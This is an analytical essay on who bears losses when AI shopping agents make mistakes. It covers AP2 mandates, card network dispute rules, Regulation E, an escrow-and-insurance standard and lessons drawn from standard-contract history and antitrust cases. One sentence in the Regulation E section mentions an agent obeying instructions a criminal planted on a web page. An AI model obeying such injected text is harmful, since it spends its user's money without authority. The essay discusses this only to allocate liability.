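Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in 2025 to create that evidence. It is a technical protocol, a shared format by which computer systems exchange messages. Its main device is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to do. One of its examples is a user who wants two tickets for a Las Vegas concert as soon as they go on sale, as near the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. Under the second version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

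1. The agent drafts a checkout mandate, which covers what it may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the user both drafts. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed mandates are still "open", because nobody yet knows which seats will be available. They name the agent's cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
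3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller sends the agent a signed checkout with the seats and the price. A seller who can't tell which seats the user would want may insist that the user come back and choose.
4. Otherwise the agent completes "closed" mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout, so changing a seat or a price afterwards would break the match.
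5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases the payment details. The card network may check it too.
6. The seller checks the closed checkout mandate against the open one, and its payment processor takes the money. The agent receives a signed receipt for the checkout and another for the payment.

If the user then disputes the charge, the seller can send in the mandates and receipts, and whoever handles the dispute can recompute the hashes and check the signatures. If the tickets cost $1,150, the record will show that the payment exceeded the user's limit and that the wallet should have refused it.

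A more likely complaint is that the tickets cost $900 and were at the back of the hall. AP2 lets developers define new limits, but each needs an exact method for checking it. Software can check "no more than $1,000", but it can't check "as near the stage as possible" unless someone turns that into a list of acceptable rows. The seller's software can therefore approve a purchase that the user reasonably thinks is wrong. The agent that may have misunderstood the request also drafts the mandates, so the user has to catch the mistake on the approval screen. Many people will probably click through that screen as quickly as they accept website terms.

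AP2's software can check that a purchase fits the mandate but not that the mandate fits what the user wanted. Letters of credit have the same weakness, but the UCP requires an importer's bank to pay when the documents comply. AP2's second version has no equivalent rule. It specifies how to verify the evidence but does not cover how to resolve disputes. The first version listed common failures and the evidence for each, but presented the list only as a guide and left liability to each payment network's own contracts. Other projects, such as the Legal Context Protocol, try to supply these missing rules.

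### Who bears the loss

Worldpay, a payment processor, gives its view of the present rules in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. If an agent has authenticated properly and fraud still occurs, the issuer generally bears the loss, as it does for other purchases made with a token (a substitute for the card number). If the agent misunderstood its user, the rules don't make clear who bears the loss, and issuers, acquirers, merchants and agent companies are still negotiating this.

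The table applies that account and the ordinary chargeback rules to the tickets.

| What went wrong | What the AP2 record can show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief took over the account | how the buyer authenticated, though the signature may look valid | issuer |
| The seller never sent the tickets | that the user paid, with no proof of delivery | seller |
| The user approved the wrong date on screen | the user's signature on the wrong date | user |
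| The agent broke a signed limit | the mismatch, and who should have caught it | unsettled |
| The agent kept to the limits but chose badly | a purchase that passes every check | user, unless the network or seller agrees to pay |

The third and fifth rows may disappoint people who expect signed evidence to protect them. Good evidence helps whichever side the rules favor, and here that is mostly the seller. AP2's designers wanted this, since merchants who fear chargebacks they cannot contest might otherwise refuse to sell to agents.

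Visa may have gone further in the seller's favor. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, which builds web agents, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The same rules reportedly require defined payment instructions, a check of the cardholder's identity, and order confirmations kept for 120 days. TinyFish found no dispute category for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, so a bank would have to fit the 12 pairs of shoes into a category meant for something else, such as goods that don't match their description, even though the shoes do match and the problem is the quantity.

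American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The company is often the issuer, acquirer and network for a purchase, so it can cover the losses itself, whereas Visa would have to impose the cost on thousands of banks. The offer also costs little while agents buy so little, and a network could withdraw it if claims grew.

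### The agent programmes and who runs them

An AI company that sells a shopping agent is neither the cardholder nor the merchant, so the existing chain of contracts may not cover it. The card networks are extending that chain. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* requires the network to register and verify an agent before it can transact. The agent then pays with its own type of token, which lets Mastercard trace each purchase. The network therefore controls access for agents as well as shops. It could presumably revoke the token of a registered agent that caused too many disputes, without a court having to decide whether software can be a party to a contract.

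In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which combines the consumer's identity and instructions with the outcome in one tamper-resistant record for use in disputes, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, works much like AP2. The merchant sees only the part of the record about the goods, and the payment network sees only the part about the payment.

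Visa's services for purchases made by agents are called Visa Intelligent Commerce. In April, Visa (2026) announced one of them, which lets merchants and agent developers handle purchases made under various protocols through a single connection. The service was then in pilot with a few partners, including Amazon's cloud business. Visa released a framework for agent payments later that month, on April 18 according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

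Google and Mastercard no longer control their protocols alone. On April 28 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association best known for passkeys, announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to its work on a common specification. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, a technical body owned by the card networks, is drafting a framework to let card companies and merchants see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. The networks thus have a large say in what counts as evidence of a consumer's authorization, and they alone control the rules that determine how much weight that evidence carries.

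x402 works without the card chain. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, explain how it uses a web status code, 402, that means "payment required". An agent asks a server for something, such as a data file. The server replies with a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server checks and settles the payment before sending the file. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in 2025, and later that year it and the internet company Cloudflare announced a foundation to look after it.

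Payments under x402 are usually in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The signed payment shows that the holder of a key agreed to pay. If the purchased file is useless, the buyer has no card issuer to complain to and cannot get a chargeback. This lack of recourse matters little for a purchase of a tenth of a cent, which nobody would dispute, but it would matter a great deal for concert tickets.

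Agents still make a tiny share of purchases. In October 2026, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agent purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business through the coming year. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use and expected to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year but did not disclose how many involved agents. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents made 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and accounted for 0.2% of their value, so the average agent purchase would be about half the size of the average online purchase.

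Usage of x402 is harder to interpret. Coinbase counted more than 100 million payments by December 2025, but one program buying data a page at a time can make thousands of payments in an afternoon. Many companies endorsed AP2 at its launch, but endorsing it required very little of them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. The card rules could still spread to agents, because several protocols can use the same card network, and the network's rules would apply to a card payment under any of them.

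### Does Regulation E cover an agent's mistake?

Regulation E is the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card or its details were lost or stolen. The limits are higher for later reports. Credit cards have a separate $50 cap.

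In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Clemens argues that Regulation E has no clear framework for agents. A consumer can authorize payment by a "card, code, or other means", and giving an agent login details presumably counts. If the agent then orders the wrong quantity, or pays an absurd price that a retailer listed by mistake and a person would have noticed, the consumer would, on his reading, have no right to dispute the purchase. He wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, to clarify that people who use agents don't give up all their rights to have errors corrected.

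An unauthorized transfer is one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. If software is a tool, as Desai and Riedl and the Ninth Circuit classed it in other contexts, the consumer arguably initiated the transfer. If the company behind the agent counts as the other person, the consumer is in the position of someone who gives a card to a relative who then spends more than they agreed. Under the official commentary, that consumer is fully liable for the excess until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. Under either reading, the consumer would have to pay for the 12 pairs of shoes.

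The consumer has a stronger case if the agent was hijacked. If a criminal plants instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them, nobody has authorized the criminal. The bureau has said that a person tricked into revealing account details has not "furnished" them to the thief, and a court could reason the same way about a tricked agent. The consumer would also have a fair argument if the bank had agreed to enforce a spending limit but let a larger payment through, since Regulation E treats an incorrect transfer as an error.

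Clemens overstates the loss when he writes that consumers would be without the dispute rights they have for every other electronic transaction. Regulation E doesn't give a refund to a person who types "12" in the wrong box either. Someone who pays by debit card and receives the wrong goods normally relies on the chargeback rules, which are private. Federal law does let credit card users dispute charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but that doesn't help when the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

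So consumers need new protection mainly for mistakes by the agent itself. The networks could provide it now, as American Express has done, because no statute prevents them from protecting consumers more than the law requires. The bureau should still settle whether a consumer can ever dispute such a mistake as unauthorized, because banks have little reason to concede a point that would cost them money. An amended Regulation E would also cover bank account payments that don't go through a card network.

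### Escrow and insurance for an agent's work

Hua and colleagues hold that no amount of training will make agents fully reliable, so users need a promise of compensation. Their Agentic Risk Standard specifies when money moves if an agent does a job badly. It is meant to work on top of AP2 or Verifiable Intent, which show that the user authorized the job, and it can use x402 for payments. Some of its designers work at Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind, and others work at two companies that build services for agent transactions.

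The standard's protections depend on what the user could lose. If an agent is making a slide deck, the user risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the agent's provider only once an evaluator accepts the work. A currency trade puts more at risk, because the provider must have the user's money before anyone can tell whether the trade went well. For such jobs, the user can also buy cover from an underwriter, who charges a premium and may require the provider to put up collateral.

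In the worked example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider's fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the provider loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the user gets back the fee and the $10, of which $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. At that premium, the underwriter loses money if such losses happen more than about once in 45 jobs. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the deal can go ahead only if the user signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

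Hua and colleagues tested the design in a computer simulation of 5,000 jobs. The amounts at stake had a median of about $55, and the chance of failure varied between providers and averaged 15%. The underwriter set the collateral by a formula that rises steeply with the estimated risk. It then charged a premium equal to its expected loss after collateral, plus a markup:

$$\text{premium} = \hat{p} \times (1 - c) \times M \times (1 + \lambda)$$

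Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated chance of failure, $c$ the share of the money covered by collateral, $M$ the amount at stake and $\lambda$ the markup. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure and $38 of collateral, the premium before markup would be 0.15 × $62, or $9.30. Simulated users bought cover when they thought their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers became less willing to take part as collateral rose.

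| | No markup | 10% markup | 100% markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs where users chose cover | 45% | not stated | 13% |
| Reduction in users' losses | 61% | not stated | 24% |
| Underwriter's final balance | −1,412 | +3,419 | positive |

Demands for collateral drove away risky providers, so some of the benefit came from jobs that never happened. The share of jobs that failed fell by between 12% and 23%, depending on the markup.

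The most revealing test used an underwriter that judged risk badly. When it missed every risky provider, it charged nothing, 82% of jobs had cover, and users' losses fell by as much as 91%. The underwriter finished at −67,483. The simulation kept paying claims in full after the money ran out, so the best figures for users depend on an insolvent company paying its debts. They also leave out premiums, which are a cost to users.

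The designers acknowledge that they did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and they call risk estimation the main obstacle. Two of their other assumptions probably make the results look better than they would be in practice. The simulated jobs fail independently, while thousands of real agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake when it changes. AIG got into trouble by selling protection against losses that arrived together, and an underwriter of agents could do the same on a smaller scale. The simulation also treats each job's success or failure as known, so there are no disputes. A receipt can show whether a currency trade succeeded, but for a ticket purchase an evaluator would have to decide whether the seats were near enough to the stage, and the standard leaves the parties to agree on the evaluator's method.

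The escrow half of the proposal needs little new law. Parties can agree to it, and the winner of a dispute has no judgment to enforce because the money is already held by someone who will release it under the agreed terms. A company that does the underwriting half, taking premiums and promising to pay for losses, is probably selling insurance under US state law, which would require it to have a licence and enough capital to pay claims. That would burden a start-up, but the run that ended at −67,483 is a good argument for keeping the rule.

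## When a shared contract protects the firms that wrote it

Insurance licensing keeps out firms that couldn't pay claims, but it also protects licensed insurers from some competition. Private standards can protect the firms behind them in the same way. Sometimes this happens without anyone planning it, because a contract that everyone uses is hard to abandon even after somebody drafts a better one. At other times, the firms behind a standard act together against rivals or customers, and competition law determines whether they may.

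### Why a worse contract can survive

A firm gains from using the same contract as everyone else, almost regardless of its terms. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner 1996) traces this gain to two sources. Learning benefits come from past use, because earlier users have found the drafting errors, courts have ruled on the wording, and investors know what the terms are worth. Network benefits depend on how many firms will use the contract in future, because courts will keep ruling on a popular contract and lawyers will stay familiar with it.

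Suppose every firm in a trade uses the same form, and its wording is worth 20 to each firm and its popularity another 10. If someone drafts a form whose wording is worth 23, a firm that adopts it alone gains 3 from the wording but loses the 10 from popularity. In the table, the value of a form's popularity is assumed to be proportional to its share of users.

| Share of other firms that have switched | Value of the old form | Value of the new form |
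|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 23 |
| 35% | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| All | 20 | 33 |

Every firm would prefer that all firms switch, but when fewer than 35% have switched, each does better by keeping the old form. The worse form therefore survives even though each firm is acting sensibly.

The result changes if part of the 10 consists of learning benefits, which the trade would lose by switching to new wording. If they account for 4 of the 10, a trade that switched together would get 23 plus 6, or 29, which is less than the 30 it has now. The trade would be right to keep the old form, at least until courts had ruled on the new one. The survival of an old contract is therefore poor evidence that it is good, and it doesn't prove that the trade is stuck with a bad one.

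Kahan and Klausner describe three ways a standard contract term can serve firms badly. A good term can become obsolete and remain standard, a poor term can become standard from the start, or a term can suit most firms while a minority would do better with a different one. The third matters when a standard expands into neighbouring markets. Separate associations maintain master agreements for derivatives, for repos (short-term loans against securities) and for securities lending, and *Isda's 'master' master agreement courts controversy* reports that many people are sceptical of a single agreement for all three.

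Lawyers may add to the inertia. A client usually can't judge the quality of a clause until something goes wrong, so a lawyer's reputation depends on results. The results of an unusual clause are harder to predict, so a cautious lawyer may choose the standard one even if the unusual one would probably serve the client better. Kahan and Klausner offer this as a hypothesis and don't claim to know how common the behavior is. The hypothesis fits the warnings that swap lawyers received in the early 1980s against changing a word of their firms' forms.

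### A clause that lawyers could not explain

Almost every modern government bond has a *pari passu* clause, a promise that the bond ranks equally with the government's other unsecured foreign debts. The promise has a clear use in a company's bond, because if the company goes bankrupt, creditors of equal rank share what is left in proportion to their claims. But no bankruptcy court divides up a country's assets. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, write that nobody really knows what the clause means in a government's bonds.

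The American hedge fund Elliott Associates bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount and refused the terms that Peru agreed with other creditors in 1996. In 2000 it persuaded a court in Brussels, which heard only Elliott's side, that a clause ranking the debt equally with Peru's other debts also required equal payment. Peru could not pay the creditors who had accepted its offer unless it also paid Elliott, so it settled to avoid defaulting on its new bonds. Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, yet they kept putting it into new bonds.

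To find out why, Gulati and Scott interviewed more than 200 lawyers who worked on government debt in New York, London, Frankfurt and Paris. About two dozen of the most senior lawyers mostly answered with stories about where the clause came from. One common story was that lawyers had copied it from company bonds without much thought when governments returned to the bond market in the late 1980s. Some interviewees called contract terms "talismans".

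Weidemaier and colleagues compared the stories with almost 200 years of government debt contracts and found that none of them adequately explained the clause. They also found that the lawyers often adapted their contracts and understood the language better than their own accounts suggested. So the image of lawyers blindly copying each other, which comes largely from the lawyers themselves, is exaggerated. The incentives that Kahan and Klausner describe could lead lawyers to keep copying a clause even if they understood it. The first government to change the clause would have had to explain the change to investors, who might have wondered whether it was preparing to default. The new wording would have helped only if it did default.

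The harm from waiting became clear with Argentina, which had defaulted in 2001 and exchanged most of its old bonds for new ones worth much less. Some creditors, led by the Elliott affiliate NML Capital, refused the exchange. A New York judge accepted their reading of the clause in 2011, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Argentina could not pay the interest due on its new bonds unless it also paid these creditors everything it owed them, about $1.3bn. In July 2014 its payment on the new bonds failed to reach their holders, who had no say in the lawsuit. In 2016 Argentina settled with the creditors who had refused the exchange.

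*Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), a post on the law professors' blog Credit Slips, pointed out that other governments' bonds had wording like Argentina's. Even so, *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) found that meaningful revisions did not begin to appear until late 2014. In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause.

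The change came soon after a trade association for the bond market published a model clause in August 2014. According to *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017), the new clauses disavow the reading that the New York courts had adopted. In the example with invented numbers, a model clause from a respected body can persuade each issuer that far more than 35% of the others are about to move. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found something similar in contracts between companies, where the key to widespread change was an industry-wide event that signalled that other lawyers were likely to revise their clauses. However, the Argentine rulings had become final only in June 2014, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so some issuers may have been waiting for the outcome.

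Scholars also disagree about whether small differences in wording between governments' clauses are deliberate. Gulati (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, reports that Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem think they are, whereas Gulati, Choi and Scott think they are random mutations in the drafting. Gulati admits to being biased on the point. The answer affects how courts should read a standard contract, because a judge is right to give a small difference some weight if the government chose its words with care, but if the difference was an accident, doing so rewards whichever creditor noticed it first.

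*Black Hole Apparitions* (Bernstein, 2017), a reply to Choi, Gulati and Scott, summarises their idea of a "black hole", a clause that lawyers repeat by rote and reword almost at random, without any court or industry body confirming what it means, until its meaning can't be recovered. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) adds that uncoordinated changes to a standard form can lie dormant until one side finds them useful in a dispute. AI agents will probably make such changes easier to find, since software can compare the wording of every bond on the market. Anyone drafting standard terms for agents should expect the other side's software to search those terms in the same way.

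The pari passu clause enriched a fund that had bought the debt cheaply, not the lawyers or governments that kept using the clause, so a bad standard can last for years without anyone deliberately preserving it.

### Ten film distributors and one contract

In the 1920s, by contrast, film companies wrote a shared contract that they could use against cinemas. Ten companies, including Paramount, made and distributed 60% of the films shown in America's roughly 25,000 cinemas. They agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract dated May 1, 1928. It sent disputes to boards made up of three managers from the distributors and three cinema owners or managers, and made the boards' findings conclusive.

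The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation et al. v. United States* (1930) describes what happened to a cinema that refused to arbitrate or ignored an award. Every distributor with a contract there had to demand a deposit, even if it had no part in the dispute. The deposit could be up to $500 per contract, so a cinema with eight contracts could face demands for $4,000. If the cinema did not pay within seven days, each distributor had to stop sending films, and after ten more days the distributor could cancel its contract. No distributor could make enough films to fill a cinema's programme, so the owner could not rely on one friendly supplier.

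A distributor that ignored an award faced a milder penalty. The cinema could end its own contracts with that distributor, and the boards would not hear the distributor's claims until it complied. The other distributors did not have to do anything.

The distributors had a respectable defence. They had spent six years discussing the contract, and they said that the cinemas had asked for it and that the Federal Trade Commission had approved it. Arbitration suited the business because a film could lose most of its rental value during a lawsuit. They also compared themselves with credit associations, whose members had long refused to deal with customers who didn't pay.

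The government replied that distributors had filed more than 94% of the claims in a typical board's records and won almost all of them, while cinemas won a little over half of theirs. This gap alone doesn't show that the boards were biased, because distributors would win most of their claims before any fair tribunal if most were for unpaid bills.

The Court found, without needing the statistics, that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade. It said that arbitration might well suit the industry, but that the ten competitors had given up their freedom to deal with cinemas on other terms and had agreed to act jointly against any cinema that broke a contract with one of them. Long discussion and good motives did not make the agreement lawful. It also did not matter whether the cinemas were unhappy, because the law protects the public's interest in competition.

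A companion case, decided the same day, concerned cinemas that changed hands. The distributors investigated each new owner, looking especially at whether they would take over the film contracts the old owner had signed. A contract cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, but firms that control almost all the supply can make an outsider accept its duties. The Court struck down this arrangement too.

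The industry kept arbitration but made it voluntary. Motion Picture News (1930) reported that Will Hays, the head of the distributors' association, believed distributors and cinemas were making progress on a voluntary system. But when the distributor Fox sued a cinema owner named Muller for breaking two of the old contracts, the state courts held that the invalid arbitration clause made the contracts entirely void, according to Quimbee's *Fox Film Corp. v. Muller*. The unlawful enforcement scheme thus left Fox without the ordinary protection of contract law.

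American courts have since become more tolerant of joint action. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply retailers, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member was not automatically unlawful unless the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A small marketplace for AI agents could therefore probably expel agents that broke its rules. A group of the largest marketplaces that agreed to expel one another's offenders would more closely resemble the film distributors.

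This distinction matters to anyone drafting sanctions for agents. Mastercard's list of dropped merchants gives acquirers information and lets them decide whom to accept, whereas the film boards left firms no such choice. A shared register of agents that have broken their terms could follow the Mastercard model and leave each seller free to ignore it. This would deter misconduct less, but a seller who thought an entry was a mistake could still deal with that agent.

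### Exchanges and the price of default

Investors in credit default swaps later accused the dealers of excluding competitors by less visible means. Dealers buy swaps at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. On an exchange, investors could trade with one another and avoid paying that difference. By the mid-2000s, shared terms had made the swaps uniform enough for exchange trading. The investors cited ISDA's contract in their complaint as one reason for this uniformity, so a standard that had helped the dealers build their business was also making it possible for investors to trade without them.

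The complaint centres on CMDX, an exchange planned by the investment firm Citadel and the exchange operator CME. It was ready to open in the autumn of 2008 but needed licences from Markit and ISDA. Markit, a data company partly owned by the dealer banks, controlled the main indices, standard baskets of credit default swaps. ISDA controlled the use of its Master Agreement. Both bodies were interested at first. Then, the investors alleged, the dealers met secretly, sometimes under cover of Markit and ISDA board meetings, and agreed to block the exchange. In March 2009 both bodies granted licences that ruled out exchange trading and required a dealer on at least one side of every swap.

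Judge Denise Cote allowed the main claim to proceed in *Value Recovery Fund LLC v. JPMorgan Chase & Co. et al* (2014). At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true. She thought the financial crisis, the defendants' innocent explanation, hardly accounted for secret meetings or for ISDA and Markit changing their minds at the same moment.

Twelve banks, Markit and ISDA settled before trial for about $1.86bn, and Judge Cote gave final approval in April 2016. ISDA also agreed to licensing changes that would make it easier for exchanges to enter the market, according to Pearson Warshaw's *In re Credit Default Swaps Antitrust Litigation* (2016), an account by one of the investors' law firms. Gulf News reported in *Banks win US judge's approval of $1.87b CDS accord* that the settlement covered about 13,000 investors.

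In Europe the dispute was about different property. When a borrower defaults, an auction sets a "final price" for its debt. If that price is 30 cents on the dollar, the seller of a credit default swap pays the buyer the other 70. ISDA claimed to own the final price. The European Commission was concerned that ISDA had refused to license it for exchange trading and that Markit had done the same with its indices, according to a press release reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*.

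The Commission accepted commitments from both in July 2016. Each promised to license its property to exchanges on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, to keep dealers out of individual licensing decisions, and to let arbitrators settle disputes. A breach could cost up to 10% of annual turnover. The Commission did not find that either had broken the law. The commitments were to run for ten years, so they should have lapsed in summer 2026.

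The evidence of a conspiracy among the banks is mixed. The defendants paid $1.86bn to settle, which defendants rarely do when they expect to win easily. But the Commission, which accused 13 banks in 2013 of shutting out two exchanges, dropped its case against them in 2015 because the evidence did not support its concerns, according to CRA's *EU drops its antitrust investigation 13 investment banks over credit default swaps*. (CRA's economists had worked for two of the banks.) The US Justice Department reportedly planned no further action either, according to Constantine Cannon's *Credit Default Swap Class Action Clears Motions To Dismiss*. The licence restrictions are more plausible than the secret agreement, because such restrictions have to be written down.

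The auction is still in dispute. Three New Mexico public funds sued the banks in 2021, alleging they had rigged it. The 2016 settlement bars the funds' claims about conduct before June 30, 2014, and the Second Circuit dismissed their appeal on that point (*In re: Credit Default Swaps Antitrust Litigation*, 2025). The two sides were still arguing over the rest of the case in November 2025, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs oppose judgment in US antitrust case over credit default swaps auctions* (2025).

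### The "competitive moat"

At ISDA's anniversary round table, Mark Brickell of JP Morgan, who chaired the association from 1988 to 1992, described the opposite of what the investors alleged. He said that medieval guilds put up barriers against competitors, whereas ISDA kept to an "open-source approach" and was careful to "never build the competitive moat". Its members therefore had to compete with newcomers as well as with each other, which he thought helped the business grow.

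Brickell is probably right about the contract. Two parties can use the ISDA form to trade swaps without being dealers, and nobody in the European or American case complained that its terms were unfair. The European case did not concern the Master Agreement, which came up in the American complaint only because CMDX wanted a licence to use it on an exchange. Brickell's chairmanship had ended 16 years before the CMDX project. Yet an association can let everyone sign its contract and still refuse a competitor something the contract depends on, such as the price that decides what a swap pays after a default.

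Drafters who want to know whether a standard for AI agents is open should therefore check who controls access as well as what the text says. Anyone may be able to copy the format of a signed mandate, but Mastercard still decides which agents can pay on its network. If it also sold its own shopping agent, it would have a reason to register competitors slowly. A promise to license on fair terms would help only if applicants could appeal a refusal to someone other than the network's operator.

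Committees need a similar safeguard, because the people who know a market well enough to write its rules usually compete in it. Markit's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission*, for example, required its index committees to have at least 25 members, including the ten largest dealers, at least six investment firms and at least five exchanges, clearing houses or other platforms. The committees could advise on how to build the indices but could not discuss licences, revenue or the merits of a new exchange. A company lawyer had to attend and take minutes, and Markit had to record every meeting and keep the recordings for five years.

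ISDA's changes were simpler. According to its licensing page, ISDA disbanded the dealer committee that had handled licences for the final price and let its chief executive decide on them instead. A separate committee, created under the American settlement, considers requests from regulated US markets. The page lists one approval from that committee, a licence for ICE Futures U.S. in July 2018. The investors had alleged in their complaint that the dealers preferred a clearing house in the same corporate group as ICE Futures U.S. because they could control it.

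The remedy came about ten years after the exchange that needed it, and the only listed beneficiary of the American procedure belonged to a group that already had the dealers' business. A rule separating technical work from licensing is much more useful before a standard spreads. The FIDO Alliance's payments group, led by members from Mastercard and Visa, could adopt such a rule now and give merchants and rival payment systems seats from the start.

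## Model contract terms for contracts made by automated systems

Technical groups such as FIDO's are standardising the evidence of what a user allowed an agent to do. That evidence does not determine what two companies owe each other when an agent does something the user did not allow. The European Law Institute (ELI), a membership body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, is drafting contract terms for these cases with UNCITRAL. Neither body sells agents or processes payments, so neither has a market position to protect. But unlike the ten swap dealers, who could use the wording they wrote in their own trades, ELI and UNCITRAL have no trades in which to use their terms.

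Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), the two reporters for the ELI project on automated contracting, expect legislation on the subject to take time because legislators have other priorities, and they offer contract terms as a more immediate solution. Version 7 of their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, published on May 28, 2026, is a working draft that ELI has not adopted.

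The draft model terms are the nearest thing so far to a master agreement for AI agents, although they are clauses to insert into a contract rather than a whole contract. Two companies put the clauses in a framework agreement, sign it once, and let their agents make the individual deals. People at both companies can read the framework agreement before any agent acts, which largely avoids the problem of terms that nobody had a fair chance to see.

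In a second version, an online platform puts the clauses in its agreement with each user, and the clauses govern the deals that users make with one another. The users never sign anything together, but English courts can find a contract in such cases. In *Clarke v Earl of Dunraven* (1897), the House of Lords held that yacht owners who had each promised a club to obey its racing rules had also made a contract with one another.

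### Which agents and which surprises

The parties first define an "eligible automated system", meaning software that either of them may use under the contract. They can list approved systems by name, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any system suitable for making or performing contracts. A list gives the most control, but the drafters don't say whether a listed agent stays eligible after its supplier replaces the model inside it.

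Each party warrants that its system is eligible. The contract can exclude the actions of an ineligible system, leaving them to the general law, or treat the use of one as a breach. A stricter term binds the party using an ineligible system to whatever the system does and requires that party to compensate the other for any losses. The contract can also bar that party from disowning an unexpected outcome.

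The draft has three definitions of "unexpected outcome". Suppose an electric fan company buys motors at $20 each, and its agent may order up to 1,000 at a time. One Monday the agent orders 10,000. The seller's system accepts at once and the seller starts packing. Nobody at the fan company notices until the following Monday, when the company writes to say it doesn't want the motors.

Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits written in the contract. If the framework agreement contains the 1,000-unit limit, the order is unexpected.

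The second definition depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected, given the type of system and its permitted purposes. The buyer would point out that it had never ordered more than 1,000 motors. The seller might answer that fan makers stock up before summer, or that everyone knows AI agents sometimes get numbers wrong.

The third depends on the limits the user set in the software. The seller may never have seen those limits, so it could lose a sale because of them. However, the draft requires each party to make its settings match the contract and to warrant that it has done so. If a clerk at the fan company typed 10,000 by mistake, the seller could claim its losses for breach of that warranty even if the buyer was not bound by the order.

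But the warranty covers the agent's settings, not its conduct. If the clerk typed 1,000 and the agent ordered more, the buyer has kept its promise, and the seller may bear the cost of a fault in software it did not choose. This makes the first definition the fairest of the three, because a seller who signed a contract with a 1,000-unit limit can program its own system to reject anything larger.

### An order for 10,000 motors

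Under the attribution clause, by default, the party that uses an eligible system bears the legal effects of what the system does, so the buyer owes $200,000. The parties can choose one of four exceptions. The table assumes the contract contains the 1,000-unit limit.

| Exception | What the buyer must show or do | Is the buyer bound after a week? |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing will help | yes |
| Option A | the order was an unexpected outcome | no |
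| Option B | it was unreasonable to expect the order; prompt notice; the seller's agreement | yes, unless the seller agrees to release it |
| Option C | the order was an unexpected outcome; prompt notice | unclear, if a week is too long |
| Option D | the order was an unexpected outcome; prompt notice | yes, if a week is too long |

Option A favors the buyer most, because the buyer doesn't have to tell the seller anything. The seller could spend the week packing 10,000 motors and learn of the problem only when it sends the invoice.

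Option B gives the buyer very little, because even without the clause a buyer could ask the seller to release it from an order. The buyer must notify the seller promptly so that the two can review the order together, and they "may determine" that the buyer is not bound. If the seller refuses to release the buyer, the buyer owes the money.

Options C and D both require prompt notice. Under Option D, a buyer who gives late notice loses the exception and owes $200,000. Option C doesn't specify a consequence, so a court would have to decide whether late notice has the same effect or only makes the buyer liable for the costs of its delay. A judge who compared the two options might conclude that the drafters left the penalty out of Option C on purpose.

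Option C also lets the buyer keep an unexpected order if it promptly says so. If the price of motors rises to $25 during the week, the buyer can accept all 10,000 and gain $50,000, and it can reject them if the price falls to $15. In effect, the seller has given the buyer a free option to buy at the original price. Lehman's swap counterparties gained from waiting in a similar way. Only the word "prompt" limits how long the buyer can wait, and the draft doesn't define it or say whether time runs from the order or from when the buyer noticed it.

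The ICC once gave banks a "reasonable time" to examine documents, but it had similar trouble with that term and replaced it with a fixed maximum. Companies using Option D should also set a fixed time limit, counted from the order. The limit could be a few hours, because a seller's warehouse may ship the same day.

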